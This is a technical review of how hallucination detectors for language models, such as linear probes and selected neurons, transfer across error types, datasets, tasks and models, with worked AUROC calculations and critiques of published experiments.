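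A probe's direction also depends on the mix of types in its training data. If the probe uses the difference between the two class means, its direction is the average of the types' directions, weighted by their shares of the training errors. For example, suppose two types have directions at right angles, each with *d* = 1.4. If each type makes up half of the training errors, the probe scores 0.76 on both. If the shares are 99.5% and 0.5%, it scores 0.84 on the common type and 0.50 on the rare one. A rare type may therefore have a low catch rate because it was rare in training, even if it is no harder to detect.

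### When the clouds are not spherical

In real activations, some directions vary far more than others, and many vary together. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records this, and all groups share it, the formula for a probe with weights *w* becomes

AUROC = Φ(*w* · δ_B / √(2 *w*ᵀΣ*w*)).

The angle between δ_A and δ_B is then not enough to predict transfer. Suppose there are only two activations, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Type A errors raise the first by 1 and type B errors raise the second by 1, so δ_A and δ_B are at right angles. The best probe for type A has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). It subtracts part of the second activation to cancel some of the noise in the first. Its AUROC is 0.88 on type A but 0.17 on type B, because raising the second activation lowers the score. If the correlation were −0.8, the AUROC on type B would be 0.83.

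The cosine between two probes is therefore only a rough guide to transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets. The cosine between two probes' weight vectors had a correlation of 0.59 with how well one probe worked on the other's data, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. Differences in *d* between datasets and uneven scatter could both contribute to the rest.

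### Mean shifts in three datasets

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) measured δ, the difference between the average activations of hallucinated and correct answers, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used TruthfulQA, HaluEval (whose wrong answers ChatGPT made up on request) and FaithDial (conversations based on a source text). The main experiments gave the models ready-made correct and hallucinated answers to read instead of having them generate their own.

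These are the average AUROCs of linear probes over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| What the probe could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All activations | 0.928 |
| Only the direction δ | 0.834 |
| δ and four more directions | 0.891 |
| Everything except δ | 0.499 |

Removing one direction out of roughly 4,000 reduces detection to guessing. Lee and colleagues conclude that a single mean shift dominates the signal.

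The drop to 0.499 is weak evidence, because a linear probe would fail after this operation on almost any dataset. Once δ is gone, the two groups have the same mean, so the best-fitting logistic probe sets every weight to zero and gives all answers the same score. The 0.834 for δ alone is better evidence. It shows that one direction carries most of the signal within a dataset, although the other directions still help, probably by cancelling noise as in the example with two activations. In a further test, a small neural network did no better than a well-tuned linear probe, so these datasets seem to contain little extra signal for a more complex probe to find.

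The average separation, *d* = 1.52, was fairly close to the 1.4 in the example. For HaluEval and FaithDial, the formula predicts the AUROC of δ alone to within 0.02. For TruthfulQA, its prediction is 0.05 to 0.07 too high, probably because the scores there depart further from a normal distribution.

Lee and colleagues then compared the directions from different datasets:

| Pair | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
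|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and HaluEval | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| TruthfulQA and FaithDial | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.121 |
| HaluEval and FaithDial | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.075 |

The cosines average 0.116 in size. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.013, so the directions have only a little in common. With the average *d*, the spherical formula predicts an AUROC of 0.55 for a probe moved from one dataset to another, or 0.45 if the cosine is negative. Lee and colleagues report only the size of each cosine, not its sign.

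They report that transfer was better when the cosine was larger, with a correlation of 0.86 over six transfers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the cosine between two datasets is the same in both directions, so six transfers between three datasets have only three different cosines. They plotted the individual transfer scores but didn't give the numbers. The scores they do give, which average 0.70, are for probes adapted to 500 examples from the new dataset, so they overstate how well an unchanged probe would do.

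### Type or dataset?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination, such as missing knowledge in one and exaggeration of a source in another. The directions may instead reflect artefacts, such as the prompt format or the way the wrong answers were made.

To decide between the two explanations, they split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories and computed δ for each half. The average cosine between the halves was 0.849, about seven times the average between datasets. They take this as evidence for the explanation based on type, because types and directions are both similar within a dataset and both differ across datasets.

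The test does rule out that the low cosines come from having too few examples to estimate δ, since half of TruthfulQA was enough to get nearly the same direction twice. But it can't separate type from dataset. The two halves share not only their types, if they do share them, but also their prompt format, their task and the people who wrote the answers. Both explanations therefore predict a high cosine. Likewise, both predict a low cosine between TruthfulQA and FaithDial, which differ in all of these respects. The available comparisons fill only two of the four cells needed:

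| | Same dataset | Different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Similar types | 0.85 | ? |
| Different types | ? | 0.12 |

The cosine should be high in the top right cell and low in the bottom left one if type determines the direction, and the reverse if the dataset does. Even where we put the two known values is a guess, because Lee and colleagues didn't label answers by type, and question categories describe subject matter.

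A small pilot experiment in the same paper comes closest to filling the top right cell, and its result points towards the dataset. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote its own answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions, of which 447 were correct and 370 hallucinated. The direction from the ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's answers, and its cosine with the direction from the model's answers was −0.095. The two directions were as different as those from separate datasets, even though the questions were the same and the types of error probably overlapped at least partly.

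The formula predicts an AUROC below 0.5 when the cosine is negative, and the measured AUROC is 0.477. However, the standard error is about 0.02, so this result is also compatible with guessing. The experiment shows that δ can change almost completely when only the source of the answers changes. It doesn't refute the explanation by type, because the ready-made wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly popular misconceptions, and the model may have made other kinds of mistakes.

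Filling the bottom left cell requires one dataset with several reliably labelled types. CuraView's training data would be a reasonable candidate, because the same model inserted all seven types of error into the same kind of document. If δ for invented facts were nearly at right angles to δ for wrong doses in that data, differences between datasets could hardly explain the angle.

### A different meaning of "hallucinated"

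The third kind of shift can occur without any change in the answers. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, annotated 800 exchanges from real conversations between people and chatbots in 2023. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model replied with a short description of the drug and its effects. The annotators marked this as a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question. A detector trained to find false statements would not flag it, and many people would consider it a better reply than instructions for making the drug.

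Such cases are common enough to matter. Of the 251 exchanges marked as hallucinated, 157 conflict with facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with the rest of the conversation. Suppose a detector separates false from true statements perfectly, and the 85 replies that conflict with the request contain nothing false. The detector can't tell these 85 from correct answers, so they get the higher score in only half of their pairs:

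AUROC = (166 / 251) × 1 + (85 / 251) × 0.5 = 0.83.

So a flawless detector of false statements would appear to be a mediocre detector of hallucinations. The actual figure would probably be somewhat higher, since some of the 85 replies may also contain false statements. More training examples with the old labels wouldn't help, because the detector already matches those labels, so someone would have to relabel the data.

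Refusals can cause a larger loss. *CHORD* (2026) sorts answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, then merges the abstentions with the correct answers to train its detector. KnowHalu's extraction rule, read strictly, would make "I don't know" a hallucination. A detector trained on CHORD's labels would learn to give refusals low scores, and each refusal would count as a missed hallucination under KnowHalu's rule. If refusals always got the lowest scores and made up a fifth of the answers labelled as hallucinated, the AUROC couldn't exceed 0.80.

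*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the labelling rule alone can affect a detector's score. Many earlier experiments had labelled answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Under such a rule, "hallucinated" effectively means "worded differently from the reference". If the reference is "blocks cell wall synthesis", the correct answer "Penicillin stops the bacteria from building their cell walls" shares only one word with it. When a language-model judge assigned the labels instead, the AUROC of perplexity, a detector based on the probability the model assigned to its own words, fell by as much as 45.9%, for one model, Mistral, on one set of questions. The judge agreed with human annotators better than ROUGE did, so the original scores were mostly too high.

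People who follow the same written definition also disagree. In the study by Ren and colleagues, three trained annotators labelled the same 200 conversations. Their agreement on which replies were hallucinated had a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the drop in a detector's performance between two datasets may therefore come simply from a change of annotators.

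All three shifts can occur at once, and a detector trained on MedHallu and tested on MedFabric would probably encounter all of them. Errors labelled fabrication rise from 0.5% to 100% of the total. The wrong answers change from free rewrites to near-copies of the correct answer, which probably makes the separation *d* much smaller for any probe that averages activations over the whole answer. MedHallu also deliberately includes true but incomplete answers, while MedFabric does not. A single low score on MedFabric can't show how much each shift contributed. Training a second detector on MedFabric would at least show how much of the loss comes from the smaller *d*, because that detector would be tested on the same near-copies without any change of mix or label.

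## Experiments that train on one type and test on another

A clean test of transfer changes the type of error between training and test and keeps everything else the same. Six things matter most:

- The model. A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and another model arranges its activations differently.
- The subject. If the omissions all concern antibiotics and the fabrications all concern surgery, a detector may simply fail on surgery.
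- The author of the text. If people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, a detector can score well by recognising the model's style.
- The correct answers. An AUROC compares errors with correct answers, so different correct answers can change the score even if the errors stay the same.
- The number of training examples. A detector trained on 49 fabrications may be weak for that reason alone.
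- The difficulty. Some errors are hard to catch even for a detector trained on them.

For example, someone could take 2,000 medical questions with one correct answer each and have a single model write four wrong answers to every question, one of each type and all of similar length. They would use half of the questions to train four detectors, one per type, and test each detector on all four types in the other half. If *A*(*i* → *j*) is the AUROC of a detector trained on type *i* and tested on type *j*, the cost of training on the wrong type is

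loss(*i* → *j*) = *A*(*j* → *j*) − *A*(*i* → *j*).

It is hard to make the types equally difficult in advance, but subtracting the cross-type score from the same-type score removes most of the effect of difficulty. Suppose a detector trained on omissions scores 0.60 on fabrications. If a detector trained on fabrications scores 0.85 on the same test, the loss is 0.25. If it scores only 0.62, the loss is 0.02, and the fabrications are just hard to detect.

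No published experiment seems to meet all six conditions, though several meet some of them.

### MedFabric's test

Kwok and colleagues base their argument that fabrications follow a different data distribution on one table in their appendix. The table covers BERT, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, three fairly small language models from 2018 to 2020 that developers can train to classify text. In the "random split", the training and test data apparently had the same mix of errors. In the "fabrication" test, the classifiers trained on other types of error and then had to separate fabrications from correct answers.

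| Classifier | F1, random split | F1, fabrication | Precision, fabrication | Recall, fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.715 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| ELECTRA | 0.874 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| DeBERTa | 0.941 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.913 |
| Average | 0.843 | 0.527 | 0.471 | 0.638 |

F1 fell by 0.32 on average, but none of the three classifiers had a drop close to that. DeBERTa, the best of them, lost less than 0.03. BERT and ELECTRA both scored 0.333, the same F1 as a detector that gives every answer the same label, and their precision and recall are also consistent with this.

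The change of type is only one possible reason that BERT and ELECTRA gave everything the same label. Their thresholds may have been badly placed, which an AUROC would have shown, or their training may have failed. Fine-tuning models like BERT sometimes produces a classifier that gives one label to everything, whatever the data. Testing the same two classifiers on new errors of the types they had trained on would have settled this. The random-split scores don't settle it because they appear to come from separate training runs.

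Two of the random-split F1 scores are also inconsistent with the reported precision and recall. F1 can never exceed the average of precision and recall, even when all three are averaged over classes. BERT's precision was 0.578 and its recall 0.703, so its F1 could be at most 0.641, but the table gives 0.715. ELECTRA's F1 is slightly too high as well. Either some figures are wrong or Kwok and colleagues averaged them in different ways. If BERT's true F1 was 0.64 or less, BERT was a weak detector even before it was tested on a different type.

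Kwok and colleagues don't give sample sizes for this test or say which version of their dataset they used. DeBERTa's result makes the released version unlikely. On that version, GPT-4o has a macro F1 of 0.60 without evidence and 0.91 with gold evidence, and a much smaller classifier that had never trained on fabrications would be very unlikely to match the second figure. DeBERTa probably had an easier test, perhaps one in which people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. MedHallu has this flaw, and a classifier that uses only word frequencies can tell its correct answers from its hallucinated ones with 88% accuracy. DeBERTa's success may therefore also have little to do with the facts in the answers.

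The table has no classifier trained on fabrications for comparison, but other results in the paper partly fill this gap. On an earlier version of MedFabric, three detectors trained on one part of the dataset had an average F1 of only 0.42 on the rest. On the released version, one of them had an AUROC of 0.47. Detectors trained on MedFabric's own fabrications did about as badly as guessing, so a low score on MedFabric for a detector trained on other errors would not be evidence of poor transfer.

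### Errors in five parts of a citation

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran a much more complete experiment in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles and in batches of 5, 10 or 15, and collected about 108,000 references. They checked each author list, title, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a paper) against OpenAlex, an open index of research. GPT-5.4-mini then searched the web for references that didn't fully match. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 labels and agreed with 93% of them.

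The probes used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In its batches of 15, the model got 54% of DOIs right, about 40% of titles, years and venues, and 13% of author lists. Only 8% of its references were right in every field.

Chen and colleagues wrote each reference as plain text with tags around every field and ran it through the model. For the title probe, they took the activations of the tokens between the title tags and labelled each token by whether the title was wrong. They trained the other four probes in the same way, each on the tokens of its own field. All references on a topic went into either the training set or the test set, and both classes had equal size. They then tested every probe on every field, which gave 25 scores:

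| | AUROC on Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|
| Tested on the same field | 0.812 to 0.922 |
| Tested on another field | 0.46 to 0.59 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field in a separate subspace, a separate set of directions in its activations. Their experiment meets more of the conditions for a clean test than MedFabric's does, because the model, the subject and the author of the text stay the same and each field has its own probe for comparison. The loss is therefore real and large, at least 0.22 for every pair of fields.

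But fields are places where an error can occur, not types of error in the sense used so far. Wrong authors can belong to an invented paper or a real one, so the author probe trained on a mixture of fabrication and misattribution, as did the other probes to a lesser extent. A wholly invented reference gives all five probes training examples of the same type of error, yet they still didn't transfer. This suggests that a detector can fail for reasons unrelated to type.

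### Could the token spans explain the failure?

One such reason is that the probes trained on different kinds of text. Author lists consist of names, years of digits, and DOIs of strings such as "10.48550". This difference lowers AUROC if each probe relies on cues that exist only in its own kind of text. A constant difference between the activations of digits and names wouldn't lower it, because every score in the field would shift equally and keep its rank.

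The results by layer suggest that this happened, at least for years. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUROC of 0.830, and declined to 0.790 near the end. By layer 2 the model has done little to combine information from different tokens, so the probe could rely mostly on the digits. It may have learned, for instance, that the model is right more often when it writes 2017 than when it writes 2022, which would not help with titles. The author probe improved with depth, reaching an AUROC of 0.935 at layer 46, but its lowest score, at layer 8, was already 0.892.

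Errors in different fields of a reference often occur together, which alone should produce a little transfer. A detector with perfect information about whether a reference's author list was correct, and no other information, would have an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.66 for title errors, based on the accuracy figures for batches of 15. The exact value depends on how often references with correct author lists also had correct titles. The real probes mostly scored 0.56 or lower. They apparently learned little about whether the model had any information about the paper, a signal that would have helped detect errors in every field.

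The same design gave a different result with Mistral-Small-24B. The probes again did well on their own fields, but Chen and colleagues describe the transfer between fields as "noticeably higher". The tags and fields were the same, so different spans alone don't reduce a probe to chance on other fields. How far the signals overlap depends on the model, and the main result may be partly due to the choice of Qwen.

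Chen and colleagues' experiments on individual neurons are also consistent with a shared signal. They looked for neurons, the units inside a model's layers, whose activity predicted errors in each field. When they multiplied the activity of 224 neurons that predicted title errors by four, correct titles fell from 76% to 5%, correct author lists from 18% to 0% and correct DOIs from 55% to 2%. The other fields may have gotten worse because the title comes first and a wrong title leaves little chance of getting the rest right, so this isn't clear evidence that the fields share neurons. Switching off the same neurons raised title accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and year accuracy by 6, but with only about 100 references per condition, gains of this size could be due to chance.

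To remove the confound, all five probes could use the activations of the same token, such as the last one in the reference, and differ only in their labels. If a probe for author errors still predicted title errors no better than the overlap in labels allows, the token spans couldn't be the reason.

### From invented entities to wrong mathematics

Obeso and colleagues report what looks like the opposite result. They trained their entity probes on long factual answers and some short trivia answers, then tested whether the probes could tell right solutions from wrong ones on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The training data had no labelled mistakes in mathematical reasoning.

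| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.714 | 0.780 |
| Token entropy | 0.782 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| LoRA probe | 0.885 | 0.875 |

(A LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's own weights. Token entropy measures how undecided the model is about the next token.)

The linear probes did almost as well here as on the long factual answers they were built for, where they scored 0.854 and 0.867. If the directions for wrong mathematics and wrong entities were perpendicular, the angle formula in the previous section would give an AUROC of 0.50, so the probes must have used something that the two tasks share.

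Solution length could explain that result without a general signal of falsehood. A solution has no marked entities, so Obeso and colleagues gave it the highest score of any of its tokens, which tends to give longer solutions higher scores. If each token in a correct solution had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-token solution would have an 18% chance of containing at least one, and an 800-token solution would have a 55% chance. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, and models get them wrong more often, so length alone could produce an AUROC above 0.5.

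Length probably doesn't explain the whole result. Perplexity and token entropy also used the highest value in the solution and would benefit from length in the same way, but they scored between 0.69 and 0.78. It would be easy to check how well length alone predicts errors. The probes may also detect difficulty or uncertainty. On the smaller model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the linear probe, so a good measure of uncertainty is enough to reach the probe's score.

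The training errors also cover more than one type. Obeso and colleagues told the labelling model that an entity had to be both real and correct in its context. A real academy with the wrong year of election therefore counts as hallucinated, although this is a misattribution. So does an entity for which the search found too little information. The probes may have transferred because they learned from a broad mixture of errors in law, medicine, history and other subjects. The result is good evidence that probes trained on such a mixture can catch some errors of a new kind, but weaker evidence about probes trained on a single type. Without a probe trained on mathematics for comparison, we can't tell how much performance the probes lost in the transfer.

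The same probe had similar AUROCs for dates, people, organisations and other kinds of entity. In the citation study, by contrast, probes trained only on author names failed on years. The two results are compatible because a probe trained on every kind of entity can combine several directions into one set of weights. They suggest that one detector may work for several kinds of error even when narrow detectors transfer poorly between them.

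Obeso and colleagues also changed the format of the answers while keeping the focus on factual errors. On short trivia answers, linear probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of probes trained on short ones. On long answers, probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long ones, and more short examples didn't close the gap. An experiment that tests only one direction may therefore mislead. The difference in format produced this gap even though the type of error hardly changed, and most comparisons between types involve a difference in format too.

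### What transfer across models means

The condition that the model stay the same is ambiguous when a detector involves two models, one that wrote the text and one that supplies the activations.

Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then used each probe to detect hallucinations in the other four models' answers as its own model read them. The AUROCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for probes checking their own model's answers. Probes on larger models consistently did better, and every probe did better on answers from smaller models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as after training on Mistral's own answers.

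*CHORD* includes a pilot test that instead trained three kinds of detector on the activations of one 8-billion-parameter model and tested them on those of another. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Ministral whose activations have the same number of dimensions, so the detectors' weights could be applied unchanged. Performance dropped to nearly random, even though the training and test data came from the same seven benchmarks.

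This failure is expected, because the 17th number in Llama's activations has no particular relation to the 17th number in Qwen's. It is also unrelated to the type of hallucination, so a test of transfer between types has to take its activations from the same model throughout. Changing which model wrote the text seems to matter much less, at least for entity errors.

### From wrong facts to things that don't exist

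In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on transfer to fabrication. They measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output while the model writes an answer. They trained a sparse linear classifier, which gives most neurons a weight of zero, to separate right from wrong answers to TriviaQA questions. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons had a nonzero weight. As a baseline, they trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

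One test used questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?", so any confident answer is a fabrication. The classifiers had been trained only on ordinary trivia.

| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on nonexistent things | The same, with random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
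| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

On four of the six models, the classifier was more accurate on fabrications than on the errors it had trained on. This contradicts the general claim that detectors trained on other errors do poorly on fabrications. But the classifier did not transfer to fabrications on Llama-3.1-8B, where its accuracy fell to 43%, lower than with random neurons. The same training procedure gave nearly perfect transfer on another Llama model.

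The high scores may partly reflect an easy test. As with the similar questions in HalluLens, a classifier could do well just by recognising refusals. In TriviaQA, the correct answers are facts rather than refusals, so the two tests differ in their correct answers as well as their errors. On Mistral-7B, a classifier using random neurons reached 80.9%, 19 points higher than on TriviaQA, which suggests that this model's refusals and confident answers were easy to tell apart. Accuracy also depends on how common each kind of answer is. If a model answers 80% of such questions confidently, a detector that flags everything is 80% accurate.

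A good score here doesn't mean that the model has a fixed set of "hallucination neurons" either. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the procedure on three question-answering datasets and confirmed that the selected neurons predict errors well, but no neuron was selected in all three. The selected neurons seem to be representatives of larger groups that vary together. This matters little for detection, because a classifier can transfer even if other neurons also carry the signal.

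### Training on some patterns and testing on others

*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the oldest of these experiments, and the one closest to a clean test. It started from 1,000 correct replies in each of three collections of conversations, including one of film recommendations. For each collection, a language model then wrote 1,000 wrong replies in each of three patterns: nonsense, confusion of one entity with another, and irrelevant content. Irrelevant content corresponds roughly to misinterpretation, and entity confusion to misattribution.

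In one study, researchers trained detectors on some patterns of hallucination and tested them on patterns absent from the training data. They report that the detectors generalised and did better on the new patterns than language models prompted with examples. This result deserves more weight than most because the conversations, the correct replies, the writer of the errors and the number of examples per pattern all stayed the same.

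This test could still be misleading, because the correct replies came from the original collections, while a language model wrote all the wrong ones. A detector that learned to recognise the model's style would catch all three patterns equally well and seem to transfer perfectly. To reduce this risk, Xie and colleagues told the model to imitate the style of the correct replies. On one collection, this brought the average distance between correct and wrong replies to 0.256, compared with 0.362 for the method behind HaluEval. On another, the distance only fell from 0.418 to 0.398, so some difference in style remained. Artefacts like this make transfer look better than it is when they are present in both training and test data, and worse when they differ between the two.

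Fabrication wasn't one of the three patterns, so the experiment doesn't directly test the claim about MedFabric. But it is evidence against the broader claim that transfer fails between any two types.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Few other experiments train on one type and test on another, and they change several things at once. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) compared errors on two datasets. In one, the prompt contains a passage that conflicts with what the model has learned, and the model errs by ignoring it. In the other, the model answers trivia questions from memory. Detectors transferred poorly between the two, and the paper recommends treating each scenario separately. But only the first dataset's prompts include a passage, and this large difference in prompts, rather than the type of error, may explain the poor transfer.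 When Simhi and colleagues changed the prompt less drastically and tested only errors the model made despite knowing the answer, their probes transferred well.

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on AMBER, which separates three types of error about a picture. The AUROC was 0.732 for objects that aren't there, 0.767 for wrong attributes such as colour, and 0.664 for wrong relations between objects. The lower score for relations may be due to poor transfer, or those errors may just be harder to detect. Telling which would require training a detector on each type.

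Contradictions and unsupported additions are perhaps the most obvious pair to test, but nobody seems to have published a full set of results for them. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) distinguishes errors that contradict the input from errors due to gaps in knowledge and argues for detection methods suited to each, but it does not measure transfer between them. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) likewise calls for research on specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination.

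The data for this comparison already exist. In RAGTruth, the same annotators labeled both conflicts and baseless information in answers by the same models to the same prompts. Researchers could train one probe on answers whose only errors are conflicts and another on answers whose only errors are baseless information, with equal numbers of each and the same pool of correct answers. Both probes would use the activations of one observer model. This would satisfy nearly all the conditions. Once the activations were available, the test would take only a few hours on a modest machine.

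The table compares the existing experiments. "Own type" means a detector trained on the kind of error in the test.

| Experiment | Training → test | Held fixed | Changed or unknown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | Other errors → fabrications | Kind of classifier | Sample sizes, dataset version and style of the answers unknown; no score for own type | F1 of 0.91 for DeBERTa; BERT and ELECTRA gave every answer one label |
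| Chen and colleagues | One citation field → another | Model, subject, author of the text | Token spans; fields aren't types | 0.46 to 0.59 on Qwen, against 0.81 to 0.92 for own field; higher transfer on Mistral |
| Obeso and colleagues | Wrong entities → wrong mathematics | Model | Subject, correct answers, scoring rule; no score for own type | 0.85 to 0.89 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.86 to 0.88 on Llama-3.3-70B |
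| Gao and colleagues | Wrong trivia answers → answers about nonexistent things | Model, author of the text | Correct answers became refusals; no score for own type | 72% to 97% accuracy on five models, 43% on the sixth |
| Xie and colleagues | Some patterns → unseen patterns | Subject, correct replies, writer of the errors, examples per pattern | Correct and wrong replies had different authors | Detectors generalised to new patterns |
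| *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* | Ignored passages ↔ errors from memory | Model | Dataset and prompt format | Poor transfer |
| *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* | One image dataset → three types in another | Test collection | Training and test datasets differ; no score for own type | 0.73 for objects, 0.77 for attributes, 0.66 for relations |

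## Transfer between datasets, tasks and subjects

Far more experiments test a detector on a new dataset than on a new type of error. When detectors do poorly on the new dataset, researchers often take this as evidence that different kinds of hallucination need different detectors. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), for instance, drew this conclusion in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* after every detector they tested fell to near chance on new data.

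This evidence is indirect. When a detector is trained on descriptions of restaurants and tested on short answers about Wikipedia articles, the mix of hallucination types probably changes, but so do the task, subject, answer length and labelling rule. Any of these changes could make the detector fail.

### A rule that only recognises the task

The three tasks in RAGTruth are answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record (data-to-text). Models hallucinate much more often in data-to-text than in the other two. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that labels every data-to-text answer as hallucinated and every other answer as correct.

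On answers from Llama 2 7B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.712, and Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe had 0.704. ReDeEP, then the leading method, had 0.733. It estimates how much the model relied on the source and how much on its own memory.

The rule's score follows from the hallucination rates. The test set has 150 answers per task, and the published rates imply that 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries are hallucinated. The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 correct ones (12.1%). If tied pairs count as half, a yes-or-no rule has an AUROC of

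(1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712.

By the same counts, only 27% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC compare two answers from the same task, so the pooled score can be high even when a detector does poorly within each task. ReDeEP scored 0.395 within data-to-text, 0.636 within question answering and 0.577 within summaries, which works out to 0.55 over all same-task pairs. To reach 0.733 overall, it must have scored about 0.80 on pairs from different tasks, where the rule scores 0.79. Nearly all of its apparent ability to detect hallucinations therefore came from ranking data-to-text answers above the rest.

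A probe can easily learn to do the same. Data-to-text prompts contain a record in JSON format, and a linear probe on Llama 2's activations recognised these prompts perfectly. Pooling over models has a similar effect. Rathmayr and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.924 when the answers of six models are pooled, but an average of 0.896 when each model is scored separately. The pooled figure is higher because the models' hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%.

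### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

A detector that has mainly learned to recognise data-to-text will fail on a dataset without that task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this with SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about passages from Wikipedia. These are the AUROCs on SQuAD for Llama 2 7B:

| Detector | Fitted on SQuAD | Fitted on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest (a non-linear classifier) | 0.658 | 0.503 |
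| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |

The linear probe lost 0.17, a real failure to transfer. ReDeEP lost nothing because it didn't work on SQuAD in the first place.

Learning the task can't be the whole explanation. A linear probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering portion also scored just 0.51 on SQuAD, although both involve questions about a passage. But the datasets were also labelled differently. People marked unsupported details in RAGTruth, whereas a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each SQuAD answer matched a reference answer.

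The researchers also trained probes on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. Linear probes had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task they were trained on, so there was little signal to transfer. On other tasks they scored between 0.45 and 0.56, an average loss of 0.06. With 150 test answers per task, each score has a standard error of about 0.05 or 0.06, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe scored highest on data-to-text (0.65) when trained on summaries, compared with 0.53 when trained on data-to-text itself.

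The choice of layer may have weakened these probes. The cross-task test used the layer that had worked best on all three tasks together, and this was perhaps the layer where the tasks were easiest to distinguish from one another. In the main results, linear probes scored 0.64 to 0.69 on the individual tasks. A random forest on Llama 3 8B did score well above chance within a task, with an AUROC of 0.74 when trained and tested on questions. When trained on each of the other two tasks instead, it scored 0.63 and 0.61 on questions, so it kept about half of its margin over chance (0.5).

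### Six subjects and five models

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, started from much stronger detectors. They used the neuron-selection method of Gao and colleagues on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained a separate classifier for each of six subjects. On average, the classifiers scored 0.783 on their own subject and 0.563 on the others. These are the averages over the five models:

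| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | **0.86** | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.53 | **0.80** | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Finance | 0.53 | 0.60 | **0.81** | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | **0.80** | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Morality | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | **0.59** |

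Except on code, where the classifier scored low even on its own dataset, the scores were high enough for a drop to be visible, and all five models showed a gap of at least 0.16. This is probably the best evidence that detectors transfer poorly between datasets.

It is much weaker evidence about transfer between subjects, because the task changes along with the subject. A "hallucination" in these datasets is a wrong label. The finance label is whether a sentence from the news is positive, negative or neutral, the moral label is a judgement on an action, and the code label is whether a program has a security flaw.

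The format of the questions may also explain the best transfer in the table, between law and science. On Mistral-7B it reached 0.87 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both subjects rely on structured reasoning. But these are the only two datasets with conventional multiple-choice questions, so the classifiers may have learned something about how the model picks between options.

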